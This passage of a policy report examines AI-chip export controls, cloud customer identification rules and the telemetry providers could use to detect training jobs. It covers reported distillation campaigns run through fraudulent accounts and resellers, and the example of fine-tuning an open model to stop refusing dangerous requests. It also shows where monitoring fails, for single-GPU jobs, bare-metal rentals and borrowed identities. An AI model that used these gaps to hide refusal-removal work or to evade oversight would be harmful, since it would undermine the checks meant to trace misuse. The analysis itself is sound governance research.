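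Congress was working on the wider problem of remote access in the same month. Li (2026) reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January. The bill would amend the law behind export controls so that the department could control remote use of a chip in much the way it controls shipment, which would remove the doubt left by the 2009 opinion. The bill would not itself require any provider to identify a customer. It will lapse unless the Senate approves it and the president signs it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

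The bureau had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule without removing it from the regulations, which caused confusion. For example, a requirement from November 2023 obliged exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China or another listed country, even if the chips were going somewhere else. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, so it was unclear whether the requirement had been suspended too.

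On 31 May 2026 the bureau answered that the requirement still applied. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) adds that data centres which might have received chips without a valid licence could keep using them for the time being. Holland & Knight (2026) told exporters and resellers to thoroughly check the corporate structure and headquarters of their customers and end users. By the summer of 2026, anyone selling advanced chips had to ask where the buyer's corporate family was based, but companies renting out time on the chips did not yet have to ask their own customers this.

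### The November 2026 rule

That changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It is an interim final rule, so it applied at once, with public comments accepted afterwards until 19 January 2027. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual round of comments before a rule takes effect (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

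The authorship is unusual. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, the bureau attributed both the writing and the direction of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. ("Super Intelligence" here simply means AI. An executive order has federal agencies using the new term.)

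#### Who needs a licence

The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, 15 CFR 744.24. A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips or servers, to re-export them from one foreign country to another or to transfer them within one, if it knows three things about where they are going:

- the chips will be used in a data centre, wherever that is;
- the data centre will give customers access, directly or indirectly, to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP);
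- those customers have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country in the bureau's Group D:5.

Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo. It has more than 20 members, among them Iran, North Korea and China (which includes Hong Kong for export purposes). The bureau will decide licence applications case by case, so approval is possible.

TPP measures a chip's computing power by multiplying its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The threshold is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A company can't avoid the threshold just by spreading the machines over several sites, because the bureau adds up the TPP of "linked data centers". These are connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If two linked sites each supply 7,000,000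 TPP to Chinese companies, the total is 14,000,000 and the control applies. If the sites weren't linked, each would stay below the threshold.

The headquarters test takes in the ultimate parent of the company that signs the contract, so a London subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in Beijing. The test applies wherever the machines are, although Johnson describes the rule as restricting exports to data centres in the embargoed countries themselves. The bureau already had controls on those exports. The new rule targets data centres in other countries that rent compute to companies from embargoed ones.

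The duty can also arise long after the chips were delivered. Suppose a data centre in Osaka buys a thousand H100s for Japanese customers and, a year later, agrees to rent all of them to a Chinese company. The original sale needed no licence under this provision, but the data centre's owner or operator must get one for the change of use, even if it took no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign product does not remove the duty. American export law often disregards a small share of American parts in a foreign-made item, but Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot rely on that allowance here.

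Data centres already supplying this much compute to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that needs a steady supply of new chips. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, the kind online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

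The bureau calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones, but the law firms dispute parts of its account of the earlier rules. Morrison Foerster objects that the rule makes significant but contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Wiley reads the 2009 opinion as having allowed such access. The dispute does not change what companies must do from now on, but those with old contracts could be investigated over arrangements they believed were lawful.

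#### The other parts of the rule

A separate provision now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because the bureau sees a higher risk in those countries that chips will be passed on to someone else. Exporters are exempt if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States, but the exemption comes with reporting, which Stan describes as monthly. American cloud companies can therefore keep equipping their data centres in Singapore without a licence under this provision, though they still have to observe the limit on supplying Chinese companies. The bureau also intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and has threatened them with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

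Finally, the bureau formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the classification that had made model weights a controlled item. This changes nothing in practice for open models, because the control had covered only closed-weight models and the bureau never enforced it.

### What data centres have to learn about their customers

The bureau requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or the D:5 countries. This duty is less detailed than the customer record in the 2024 proposal, but an operator still needs much of its customer information to apply the licence test. The operator has to establish where a customer is headquartered, trace its ownership to the ultimate parent, and work out how much compute it supplies to customers whose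 ultimate parent is in a listed country.

Export law defines knowledge in much the same broad way as the 2024 proposal, so ignorance is a weak defence. A data centre operator that rents a thousand GPUs to a newly formed company in Singapore without asking who owns it would be taking a considerable legal risk.

Because the control covers indirect access, it is harder to get around through a reseller than a simple duty to know one's direct customer would have been. If the Osaka data centre rents its chips to a reseller with Chinese corporate clients, it may still need a licence, so it has a reason to make the reseller disclose where those clients are based. It has much less reason to ask for their names, and none to ask which of their employees will log in.

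How many of its customers an operator must consider depends on whether it totals compute for each customer separately or for all of them together. The bureau's explanation refers to a significant volume of compute for "an entity", which suggests a separate total for each customer. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to compute that a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides to "companies" from the listed countries, which suggests one total for all those companies. The firm advises the industry to comment on how the total should be calculated.

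The choice greatly affects small customers. If the limit applies to each customer separately, an operator can ignore anyone who rents fewer than several hundred GPUs. If it applies to all customers combined, 800 small Chinese companies renting one H100 each would exceed it, and a large provider would need to know where every business customer is headquartered. Some operators would probably ask for this at sign-up. Others might find it simpler to turn away customers from the listed countries or, as Morrison Foerster suggests they consider, serve them from separate facilities.

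Even on the wider reading, the operator would learn a company's nationality and little else. A private individual has no headquarters or parent company, so the test hardly fits someone who rents a GPU in their own name. A French company and an American one would both pass immediately, whatever their staff were doing with the machines. The rule does improve on the 2024 training report by covering running models as well as training them. The bureau mentions both among its reasons, and the licence requirement depends on how much compute the customers can use, with recommender systems as the exception. But this broader coverage applies only above 12,000,000 TPP.

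The two schemes have almost opposite geographic scope. The 2024 proposal covered American providers but not their foreign subsidiaries or foreign competitors. The November rule applies equally to a Japanese or Emirati data centre and to an American company's site in Dublin, provided the chips fall under American export law. It seems to leave out data centres inside the United States, because the licence requirement attaches to chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Nvidia does none of these when it sells a chip to a data centre in Virginia. Wiley observes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud access without entirely overturning it. In general, using a computer in Virginia from Shanghai still does not count as exporting the computer.

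### Renting one GPU today

When an ordinary customer rents a single H100 from an American provider for an evening, no federal rule in force requires the provider to collect the customer's legal name and street address, check them against a document, or log the IP addresses the customer used. Those duties were only in the unfinished proposal. The November rule adds nothing for this customer unless the machine is abroad and the customer is a company from a listed country, and even then one GPU counts only as a small part of a much larger total.

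US sanctions law still bars American companies from doing business with sanctioned people and organisations, however small the sale, so a careful provider checks customers' names against the government's lists. But the law doesn't specify how a cloud company should verify that a name is real, and a false name that matches nobody on the lists will pass. Billing also normally leaves a payment reference and a record of the hours used.

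Most providers hold more than this because they want to get paid, prevent abuse of free trials and keep out customers who attack other computers. But no US customer-identification rule prevents a provider from asking for only an email address and a working card, or from stopping its collection of passports at any time.

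## How far the name on an account can be trusted

In most countries, cloud providers decide how carefully to identify customers, and many require only a working payment card. A card is better evidence of identity than it may seem, because a bank has usually checked the cardholder already. It can still lead an investigator to the wrong person, or to a company but no individual.

### Signing up in 2026

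AWS asks a new customer for an email address, contact details, a payment method and a billing address, then has the customer enter a code sent to their phone. The account usually works within minutes, though activation can take up to a day. AWS calls the phone step "identity verification", but it proves only that the customer can receive messages or calls on that number.

Lambda, the GPU specialist, is stricter about payment cards. According to Lambda's *Managing billing*, it accepts only major credit cards, not debit or prepaid cards, and places a $10 hold to confirm that the card is valid. It also sells only to listed countries, including the United States, Japan and nearly all of the European Union, but not India or China.

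Runpod takes cards through the payment company Stripe and cryptocurrency through outside processors. In its *Billing overview*, Runpod tells customers paying in cryptocurrency to complete any required know-your-customer check before their first payment. A customer who pays in cryptocurrency, which many people think of as anonymous, may therefore have to prove more about themselves than one who pays by card.

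E2E Networks, a GPU provider in India, does much more to verify its customers because Indian rules require it. E2E Networks' *Customer validation* explains that the company checks the identity of the person who signed up before the account can create anything. Indians can use Aadhaar, the national identity number, and confirm it with a code sent to the phone linked to it. Foreigners show a passport, driving licence or national identity card and take a selfie for comparison.

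| Provider | How customers pay | Identity document at sign-up | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, outside India | Any valid payment method | Not among the usual steps | Not mentioned |
| Lambda | Major credit card | Not among the billing steps | No |
| Runpod | Card, or invoice above $5,000 | Not among the billing steps for cards | Yes, with any required identity check |
| E2E Networks | Prepaid credits | Yes, except for some Indian organisations | Not mentioned |

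Three of these four providers still ask ordinary customers who pay by card for little more than an email address and a payment method, which the Department of Commerce heard was the norm in 2021. An American renting a GPU from E2E must show a passport or similar ID, but can open an AWS account in the United States with a card and a phone.

Providers learn more about customers who spend more. Runpod sets a default spending limit of $80 an hour, and anyone who wants it raised immediately has to tell the support staff what they are doing. Customers who want invoices have to talk to the sales team. E2E may keep GPUs off a new account until the customer requests them. But one GPU for an evening costs a small fraction of Runpod's limit, so a customer with a small fine-tuning job would never need to explain it to Runpod's support staff.

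### The card as an identity check

DigitalOcean, a cloud company popular with small developers, says in *Why do I need to enter a payment method?* that it uses payment information to verify identity and keep out spammers and bots. Google Cloud tells customers to enter a name, address and contact details that exactly match those held by the card issuer, and warns that it may refuse prepaid and virtual cards.

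These companies rely on the bank's identity checks. If the customer's details match the bank's records, the provider has fairly good evidence that the account carries the name of a real cardholder, and an investigator can ask the bank for more information. A credit card is probably stronger evidence than a prepaid one, because the bank is lending money and wants to know who has to repay it. The provider still doesn't know whether the cardholder is the person using the account. The user could be the cardholder's employee or child, or someone who stole the card.

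Payment checks also serve a different purpose from identification. Latitude.sh, a company that rents out servers, lets new customers either show a government identity document or buy $100 of credit. Either may be enough to discourage a spammer who wants thousands of free accounts, but only the document shows an investigator who the customer is.

The evidence may not last either. When Google cannot verify a payment method, it may ask for a copy of a card or bank statement, which it automatically deletes after 90 days, according to Google's *Verify payment information to continue*. This protects customers' privacy, but an investigator who starts work six months after a model appears online will be too late to see these documents, although the account details may remain.

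#### Accounts with several users

A company account's record can be accurate without identifying the person who used the account. AWS advises companies to open accounts with a shared email address such as "it.admins" rather than an employee's own, so that they keep access when people leave. It also advises them not to use the main login for routine tasks. The contact address may therefore not identify anyone, and whoever ran a particular job probably used another login that the company created.

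E2E checks identity documents, but its rules have a similar effect because one validation covers the whole account. A colleague who is new to E2E can accept an invitation and work under the owner's validation without showing any document. If the validated person leaves, the owner can nominate someone else and revoke the earlier validation, as long as the account always has at least one validated person.

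The identity check establishes who is responsible for the account. In a two-person start-up, that may be enough. In a university laboratory with forty users, the provider's record leads to the laboratory, and the investigator then depends on the laboratory's logs and its willingness to share them.

### Identity rules in India and China

India already has a rule rather like the one the United States proposed, and in several respects it is broader. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT-In, is the government's cybersecurity agency. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private servers to record, for every customer:

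- a validated name, address and contact number;
- the dates of hire;
- the IP addresses the provider allots to the customer or the customer uses;
- the email address, IP address and time of registration;
- the purpose of hiring the service;
- the customer's "ownership pattern", meaning who owns it.

Providers must keep these details for at least five years after the customer leaves. The directions were due to take effect 60 days after 28 April 2022, but companies asked for more time to build a way to validate customers. CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) postponed the validation requirement to 25 September.

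India's directions apply to customers of any nationality, whereas the American proposal focuses on foreigners. An Indian cloud provider should therefore have a verified name for an Indian student who rents a GPU from it.

#### How providers carry out the Indian rule

CERT-In does not explain in the directions how a cloud company should validate a name. It attached a list of acceptable documents, but only a separate duty for cryptocurrency businesses refers to it. Providers have worked out their own procedures, which differ.

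AWS verifies the identity of customers with a contact or billing address in India, according to its *Manage accounts in India*. Individuals can use a tax card, voter card or driving licence, and businesses can use a tax card or certificate of incorporation. AWS checks that the document number is valid and that the name on the account matches the document. Customers cannot use its services until they pass. A company must also name a "key managerial person", such as a director. If a customer later changes the verified name or document, AWS checks again.

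E2E makes a large exception for Indian organisations, which can skip the identity check by supplying their goods and services tax number and making a payment of any amount. The tax number belongs to a registered taxpayer, so the record still leads to an organisation. But E2E has not verified any individual, so an investigator has to ask the organisation which of its people did the work.

The two companies' methods also show different things. Matching a name to a valid document shows that the identity exists. A selfie, or a code sent to the phone linked with an Aadhaar number, adds some evidence that the identity belongs to the customer. An investigator needs both, but a rule that requires only a "validated" name does not guarantee the second.

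Companies may also keep only part of the identity data they check. E2E Networks uses an outside partner for the Aadhaar check and does not receive or store the full 12-digit number, only enough data to prove that the validation succeeded. This limits the damage from a breach of E2E's systems, but it also leaves investigators more dependent on the name, phone number and other details in the account.

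#### Stated purposes and logs

The purpose of hire, an item on CERT-In's list, is a limited guide to what a customer runs. It looks like the most useful item for finding a particular kind of AI work, since neither American customer records nor bank details include anything like it, but AWS asks customers to select their primary purpose when they open the account. The answer therefore describes the account as a whole, and the customer may rent a GPU for something quite different two years later. Even an honest answer such as "machine learning" would not single out the job an investigator is looking for.

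E2E asks a second question at sign-up that is closer to the concerns behind the November 2026 export rule. Customers must state whether their company or its parent is registered in a country that American export law restricts. If they answer yes, they must send an export licence letter and wait up to 72 hours for a review before they can continue. The question will identify restricted companies that answer honestly, and E2E can cite the false answer if others lied, but the answer alone is only the customer's word.

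The directions also require service providers and data centres to keep logs of all their computer systems for a rolling 180 days, within Indian jurisdiction. Identity details therefore outlast the logs by years. If an investigator brings an IP address and a time within six months, the provider may have both the customer's name and logs of the session. After that, the provider should still have the name and IP addresses, but it may have deleted much of the evidence that could confirm the customer's machine did the work.

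#### Compliance and use

ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark removed their servers from India in 2022 instead of complying, because their virtual private networks are meant to hide users' IP addresses and keeping customer records would have defeated that purpose. AWS and E2E stayed and built the checks, so the rule is evidently manageable for businesses that rent out machines. This is evidence against the more pessimistic American predictions about cost, but it doesn't show how many smaller hosts comply.

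CERT-In can order a provider to supply information for responding to or preventing cyber incidents, and can set the format and deadline. A brief on the directions by the Internet Society (2022), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, highlighted this power and the five-year retention period. CERT-In's list of incidents includes attacks on AI systems but, like the American proposal's definition of malicious activity, would hardly cover fine-tuning alone. There is little public evidence that the records have led Indian investigators to the right customer, whether for cyberattacks or anything else.

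China adopted stricter rules earlier. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires companies to obtain users' real identities before providing services such as internet access, phone lines, domain registration or online publishing. Alibaba Cloud, for example, requires real-name registration from customers who rent servers in mainland China. Chinese phone companies must also register subscribers under their real names, so a verification code sent to a phone ties an account to an identity much more firmly than in a country where anyone can buy a SIM card for cash.

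That gives the Chinese authorities several overlapping records of the same person. Those records are of little use to an investigator elsewhere without the authorities' cooperation, and they would still identify the wrong person if someone used another person's registered identity.

### False names, borrowed names and resellers

The best recent numbers on false identities in AI concern access to finished models, not GPU rental. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its model Claude by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies could not have signed up under their own names.

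The AI companies got access through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

The operations continued after Anthropic published its findings. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributes the largest to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. One pool used in that campaign contained nearly 5,000 accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. Moonshot used a network of 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Zhipu used 273 accounts over ten days. These are Anthropic's own counts, and it competes with the companies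 it accuses, but only Anthropic can see all the accounts.

Sign-up details did not stop any of this, and they don't seem to have done much to identify who was responsible. In the February cases, Anthropic did that using IP addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and tips from other companies. It noticed that accounts shared payment methods and were active in coordinated patterns. In one case it traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and in another it matched the metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

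A GPU provider could use some of the same methods, since it also has IP addresses, payment details and times of use. But unlike Anthropic, it does not receive the customer's prompts. Twenty thousand accounts doing the same thing eventually stand out, but a small fine-tuning job needs only one account for one evening, so the provider would not have much of a pattern to look for.

Anthropic says it currently may ask for identity documents when it sees signs of a problem, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail the check. This is cheaper and less intrusive than checking everyone, but a single small job may show no such signs and so never trigger a check.

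#### Records that are correct but misleading

An account record can be accurate in every detail and still identify the wrong person, most simply when the customer is a reseller. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so correctly identifying whoever ran the pool would not have shown whose requests they were. Similarly, a cloud provider that rents GPUs to a reseller has a real name and a paid invoice, but they belong to the reseller and not to whoever fine-tuned or ran the model.

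Shell companies can also hide who a customer is. Anthropic found that MiniMax, another of the seven, had set up its own reselling service through a company that had no obvious links to it and did not disclose its owner. Such a company's certificate of incorporation would be genuine, so a provider would have to find the owner behind it. That is why the 2024 proposal covered beneficial owners and the November 2026 export rule covers the ultimate parent.

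When an account is hijacked, the customer of record is the victim. One criminal group in the September findings stole a company's key to an AI service and used it to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks. Anyone who looked up the key would have found a legitimate business. The same can happen with a cloud account, in which case even a strict identity check by the provider would have verified the victim rather than the attacker.

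#### A prosecution over rented computers

Prosecutors have brought criminal cases involving false identities and rented computing, though not over open models. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Nebraska man with cheating two large cloud companies out of more than $3.5 million of computing, which he used to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. They alleged that he opened accounts under various names, email addresses and companies that he ran. He pleaded guilty later that year.

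The sign-up checks failed, because the companies gave him access to a great deal of computing through those accounts. Investigators still found him, but the providers had lost millions of dollars and had a strong reason to look for him. He also had to turn cryptocurrency into money he could spend, which left a second trail. Someone who pays $20 for a GPU and releases a model for free causes the provider no loss and leaves no proceeds to trace.

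### What bank checks can teach

Banks have checked their customers for decades under threat of heavy fines, so their record should give a rough idea of what a rule for cloud companies could achieve. Some of the clearest evidence is about businesses that set up companies for clients, which face international standards similar to those for banks.

For *Global Shell Games*, published in 2012, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that set up companies, in 182 countries. The emails asked for a company whose real owner nobody could trace. Some of the invented customers looked harmless, while others resembled corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. Under international standards, the firms should have asked all of them for identity documents.

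Of the replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent did not ask for any. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, so compliance was not best where legal systems were strongest. Years of international pressure on the havens may explain the difference. Similarly, some American banks ignored their reporting duties until regulators began to impose penalties.

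The experiment is old, and it tested company formation rather than bank accounts, where checks are probably tighter. The firms only had to reply to an email, so some might have asked for documents before completing the sale. Still, cloud hosting resembles company formation in that both include many small sellers who compete on price and speed, serve customers they never meet, and seldom suffer if a customer turns out to have lied. A legal duty to check identity would probably work well at AWS, which already checks identity in India, but unevenly among small hosts unless somebody inspected them.

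Banks also get a second chance to check a customer's identity, which GPU providers lack. A bank account usually stays open for years, and if a customer described as a retired teacher begins receiving large sums from abroad, the bank can ask again. Someone who rents a GPU may finish before the first monthly bill, which leaves the check at sign-up as the only one.

How much this weakens the records depends on who is renting. The Chinese companies lied because Anthropic would have refused them, and the Nebraska man lied because he did not intend to pay. A hobbyist who removes an open model's refusals out of curiosity expects no trouble from a cloud provider and has little reason not to use their own card, even if they publish the result under an invented name. Today's ordinary billing record is probably accurate for that person. People who plan to do harm with the model have far more reason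 to hide, so the accounts an investigator most wants to trace are the most likely to be in somebody else's name.

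## What a provider can tell about the job a customer runs

Even a customer's real name is of little use to an investigator unless something connects the account to the job in question. A company that rents out GPUs does not normally look at a customer's model or data, but it can measure how hard its own machines are working. These measurements sometimes show that a customer is training a model rather than running one or rendering a film, but not what the customer is training it to do.

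### Billing data and monitoring data

To bill a customer, a provider has to record the type of GPU, the number rented and the hours. It also meters the data entering and leaving the data centre, and may charge for it. Providers also monitor their machines, mainly to find faults and run them efficiently. Nvidia's data-centre software reports how busy each GPU is and how much power it draws, and network switches log the traffic between machines. *An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* (2025) describes a tool that combines such data to map each AI job to the GPUs and network links it uses.

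The table largely follows how Heim and colleagues sorted the readings in March 2024, after they interviewed six commercial providers. The last column applies each reading to one GPU a customer rents for an evening.

| Reading | Does the provider have it? | What it shows about the evening's job |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of GPUs, hours | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer can have done |
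| Data in and out | Yes, metered and sometimes billed | Whether a file the size of a model arrived |
| Power draw | Often, from monitoring | Whether the GPU was busy, and perhaps with what |
| Traffic between machines | Often, from monitoring | Very little, because the job uses one machine |
| Activity of the GPU and its memory | Some providers, from closer monitoring | A pattern that may suggest training or inference |
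| Code, training data and settings | No | What the customer was doing |

A provider can rule out some jobs from the bill alone. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so in five hours it can do at most about 2 × 10^19. If training a model with 8 billion parameters from scratch takes 10^24 operations, the same chip would need more than 30 years. A customer billed for five hours on one H100 therefore didn't train such a model from scratch in that time, but the provider can't tell from the bill whether the customer used the machine for fine-tuning, inference or graphics, or left it idle. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting and describe it as an upper limit on what a customer has done.

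A provider can learn a little more from how much data a machine receives. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model is a 16-gigabyte file, and the provider could notice that much data arriving soon after the machine starts, but a film studio's project files can be just as large.

Closer monitoring is not always possible. Some customers rent "bare metal", a whole machine with none of the provider's software on it. The provider still controls the network but has difficulty reading GPU activity. Even where monitoring works, someone has to be able to match the readings to jobs. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) uses only the last 10 days of several months of monitoring data from a shared GPU cluster, because there was no precise record of which job had run on which GPU before then. A commercial provider knows from its billing records which customer had each machine, but it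 would also have to keep the readings long enough for an investigator to request them.

### How training looks different

In each training step, the GPU runs examples through the model, works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, and updates the weights. During inference, it only runs the model forwards. This difference affects how much power the GPU draws from moment to moment.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded the power of individual GPUs about ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. In fine-tuning, the forward calculation draws a short burst of high power, and the backward calculation then draws power for longer and less steadily. At regular intervals, the program pauses to save its progress and the power drops almost to the level of an idle GPU. In inference, the GPU draws a lot of power while it reads the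 prompt and less while it generates the answer. Under continuous use, its power doesn't drop deeply and regularly as it does in fine-tuning.

Training and inference also differ in their power use across whole data centres. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarises earlier measurements in commercial clouds, where the GPUs in a training job peaked together and left about 3 percent of the power capacity spare. Inference left about 21 percent because its peaks coincided less.

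Other measurements can help a provider distinguish AI jobs from other computing. AI jobs often use less precise numbers than scientific computing does, and a provider could in principle count operations at each level of precision. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), this doesn't reliably separate training from inference, because some developers also train large models with low-precision numbers. A more direct test would be to check whether the weights in the GPU's memory change, since they change during training but not during inference. Heim and colleagues considered this impossible in 2024, but the 2025 paper estimates that it is less than three years away.

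Separating fine-tuning from other training is harder because both go through the same steps. A provider could make an informed guess from the job's size. If the GPU's memory is nearly full for three hours and the power readings look like training, the customer is probably adapting an existing model, since three hours is too short to train one that large from scratch.

### Classification experiments

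Researchers were classifying computing jobs from monitoring data before chatbots became popular. Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021), in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, published monitoring logs from a university computing cluster, partly to help operators find wasted capacity and policy violations. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, invited others to identify jobs from those logs. They supplied 3,430 labelled jobs covering 26 variants of ten neural network designs, most of them for images. A classifier had to identify the variant from one minute of seven GPU readings, including power, temperature and memory use.

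The challenge's best classifier was right 93 percent of the time when given a minute of data from the middle of each job. The same method was right about 82 percent of the time on the first minute, probably because loading data looks much the same whatever the model. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because many jobs ran on several GPUs with a separate recording for each, and recordings of one job could have ended up in both the training and the test data. More importantly, every labelled job was a training run, so although the challenge showed that GPU readings differ between kinds of model, it could not test whether they also differ between training and inference.

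#### Large clusters

A big training job is easy to see on a network because its GPUs constantly exchange results. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) analyzed this traffic on a commercial training platform with help from Huawei Cloud. As is usual for cloud providers, the company knew which machines each customer rented, but not how many jobs they had started or how those jobs were set up. From one minute of network records, the system grouped the GPUs into training jobs with 100 percent accuracy.

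The platform was for training language models, so the system had to work out which GPUs were working on the same job, but didn't have to distinguish training from graphics or weather forecasting. It still shows how much a provider can reconstruct without opening a file. But traffic between GPUs inside one machine never reaches the network switches, and a fine-tuning job on a single GPU sends nothing to other machines.

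Power readings have a similar limit. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for detecting large training runs from a single meter for a whole facility. Such runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls at that rate. In simulated data, the method detected at least 96 percent of large runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Any other machinery with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

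Their simulated data centre also ran four fine-tuning jobs in the background, with or without the large run. Together these jobs accounted for 5 percent of the AI machines' peak power. Kimpson and colleagues were not trying to detect them, and counted a result as correct if the method raised no alarm while all four were running. In a facility with thousands of GPUs, one customer's evening of fine-tuning would use a much smaller share of the power.

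#### A single GPU

Small jobs are also too common to stand out. On the cluster studied in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, most jobs asked for one GPU, and the researchers collected only seven samples of work that spanned several machines.

For these jobs, the provider has to measure the GPU itself. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a newer data-centre chip than the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The recordings of AI training included full fine-tuning and LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights. Their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy when tested on models that were not in its training data.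 The moment when the GPU updates the weights was particularly easy to recognise.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning on one GPU leaves a physical trace, but detecting it this way takes equipment that providers do not normally have. The probe took 10 million readings a second, while Nvidia's data-centre software offers at most ten. Gargiulo and Kulp found they could discard all but one reading in 256 with little loss, but that still leaves about 39,000 a second. They also used one chip in a controlled setting, and made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update.

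The classifier's accuracy may not carry over to new workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a version of it on new recordings. That version labelled every recording of a model reading its prompt, which is part of inference, as training. The new workloads differed from the ones it had learned from, so the test was not a fair comparison of methods. But a cloud company would routinely face the same problem, since its customers choose what to run.

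Less frequent readings may be enough in some cases. Kimpson and colleagues cite work by Rahman and Tajdari, who identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy from telemetry that the GPU itself reports once a second, including power, utilisation and memory. These readings matter more for ordinary providers than the current probe does, because providers could collect them with existing software. A provider that collected and kept them could probably tell that an honest customer had used a GPU for training, but how often it would be wrong across a whole cloud is much less certain.

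### Providers as record keepers and verifiers

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies use these readings to help regulate AI. As record keepers, the companies would store information, most of which they already collect, for use after an incident. As verifiers, they would actively check who the customer is, what type of job the customer is running and how much compute it uses. A regulator could then compare an AI developer's reports with those of a separate business.

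They suggest a procedure for checking the type of job. The provider first lists the hardware it offers that could train a leading model, then builds a classifier from examples of known jobs on that hardware. Customers who want that much hardware have to identify themselves and declare how they intend to use it. If the readings do not match the declaration, or the classifier is unsure, the provider follows up with the customer.

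This is a reasonable plan for a few dozen customers who each spend millions, because the provider's account managers already talk to them and an error in the classifier leads to a phone call. Heim and colleagues also acknowledged the classifiers' weaknesses. Researchers had mostly tested them on jobs they ran themselves, with more uniform software and fewer kinds of hardware than a real cloud has. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if the provider reported its suspicions to a regulator. Somebody would have to keep updating the classifier as new algorithms and chips changed the patterns, and some customers would try to disguise their work. The plan would also leave companies that train models in their own data centres to check themselves.

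The main difficulty with small jobs is that the procedure's first step excludes them. Heim and colleagues wanted this partly to protect the privacy of ordinary customers. If a provider dropped that filter and classified the work on every rented GPU, even a small error rate would produce many false alarms.

Their case for record keeping holds up better at this scale. A provider that stores the hours, the type of GPU and some telemetry can later compare them with a lead from elsewhere, such as the date someone uploaded an altered model, even if it didn't recognise the job at the time.

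### The same job with different data

Suppose two customers fine-tune the same open model, each on one H100, with the same number of examples of the same length. One is teaching the model to write medical notes in Welsh, and the other is teaching it to stop refusing dangerous requests. For each customer, the provider's records show one GPU rented for the same few hours, with a pattern of power and memory use that suggests training.

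They look alike because software turns the examples into numbers, which the GPU then multiplies by the model's weights. In a standard model, the meaning of the words changes the values of those numbers but not how many multiplications there are. The amount and order of the arithmetic depend on the design of the model, the length of the examples and how many examples the GPU handles at once. Wang and colleagues' list of what shapes the power readings of a fine-tuning run includes the model, the training method, the length of the examples and the type of GPU, but not the subject of the examples.

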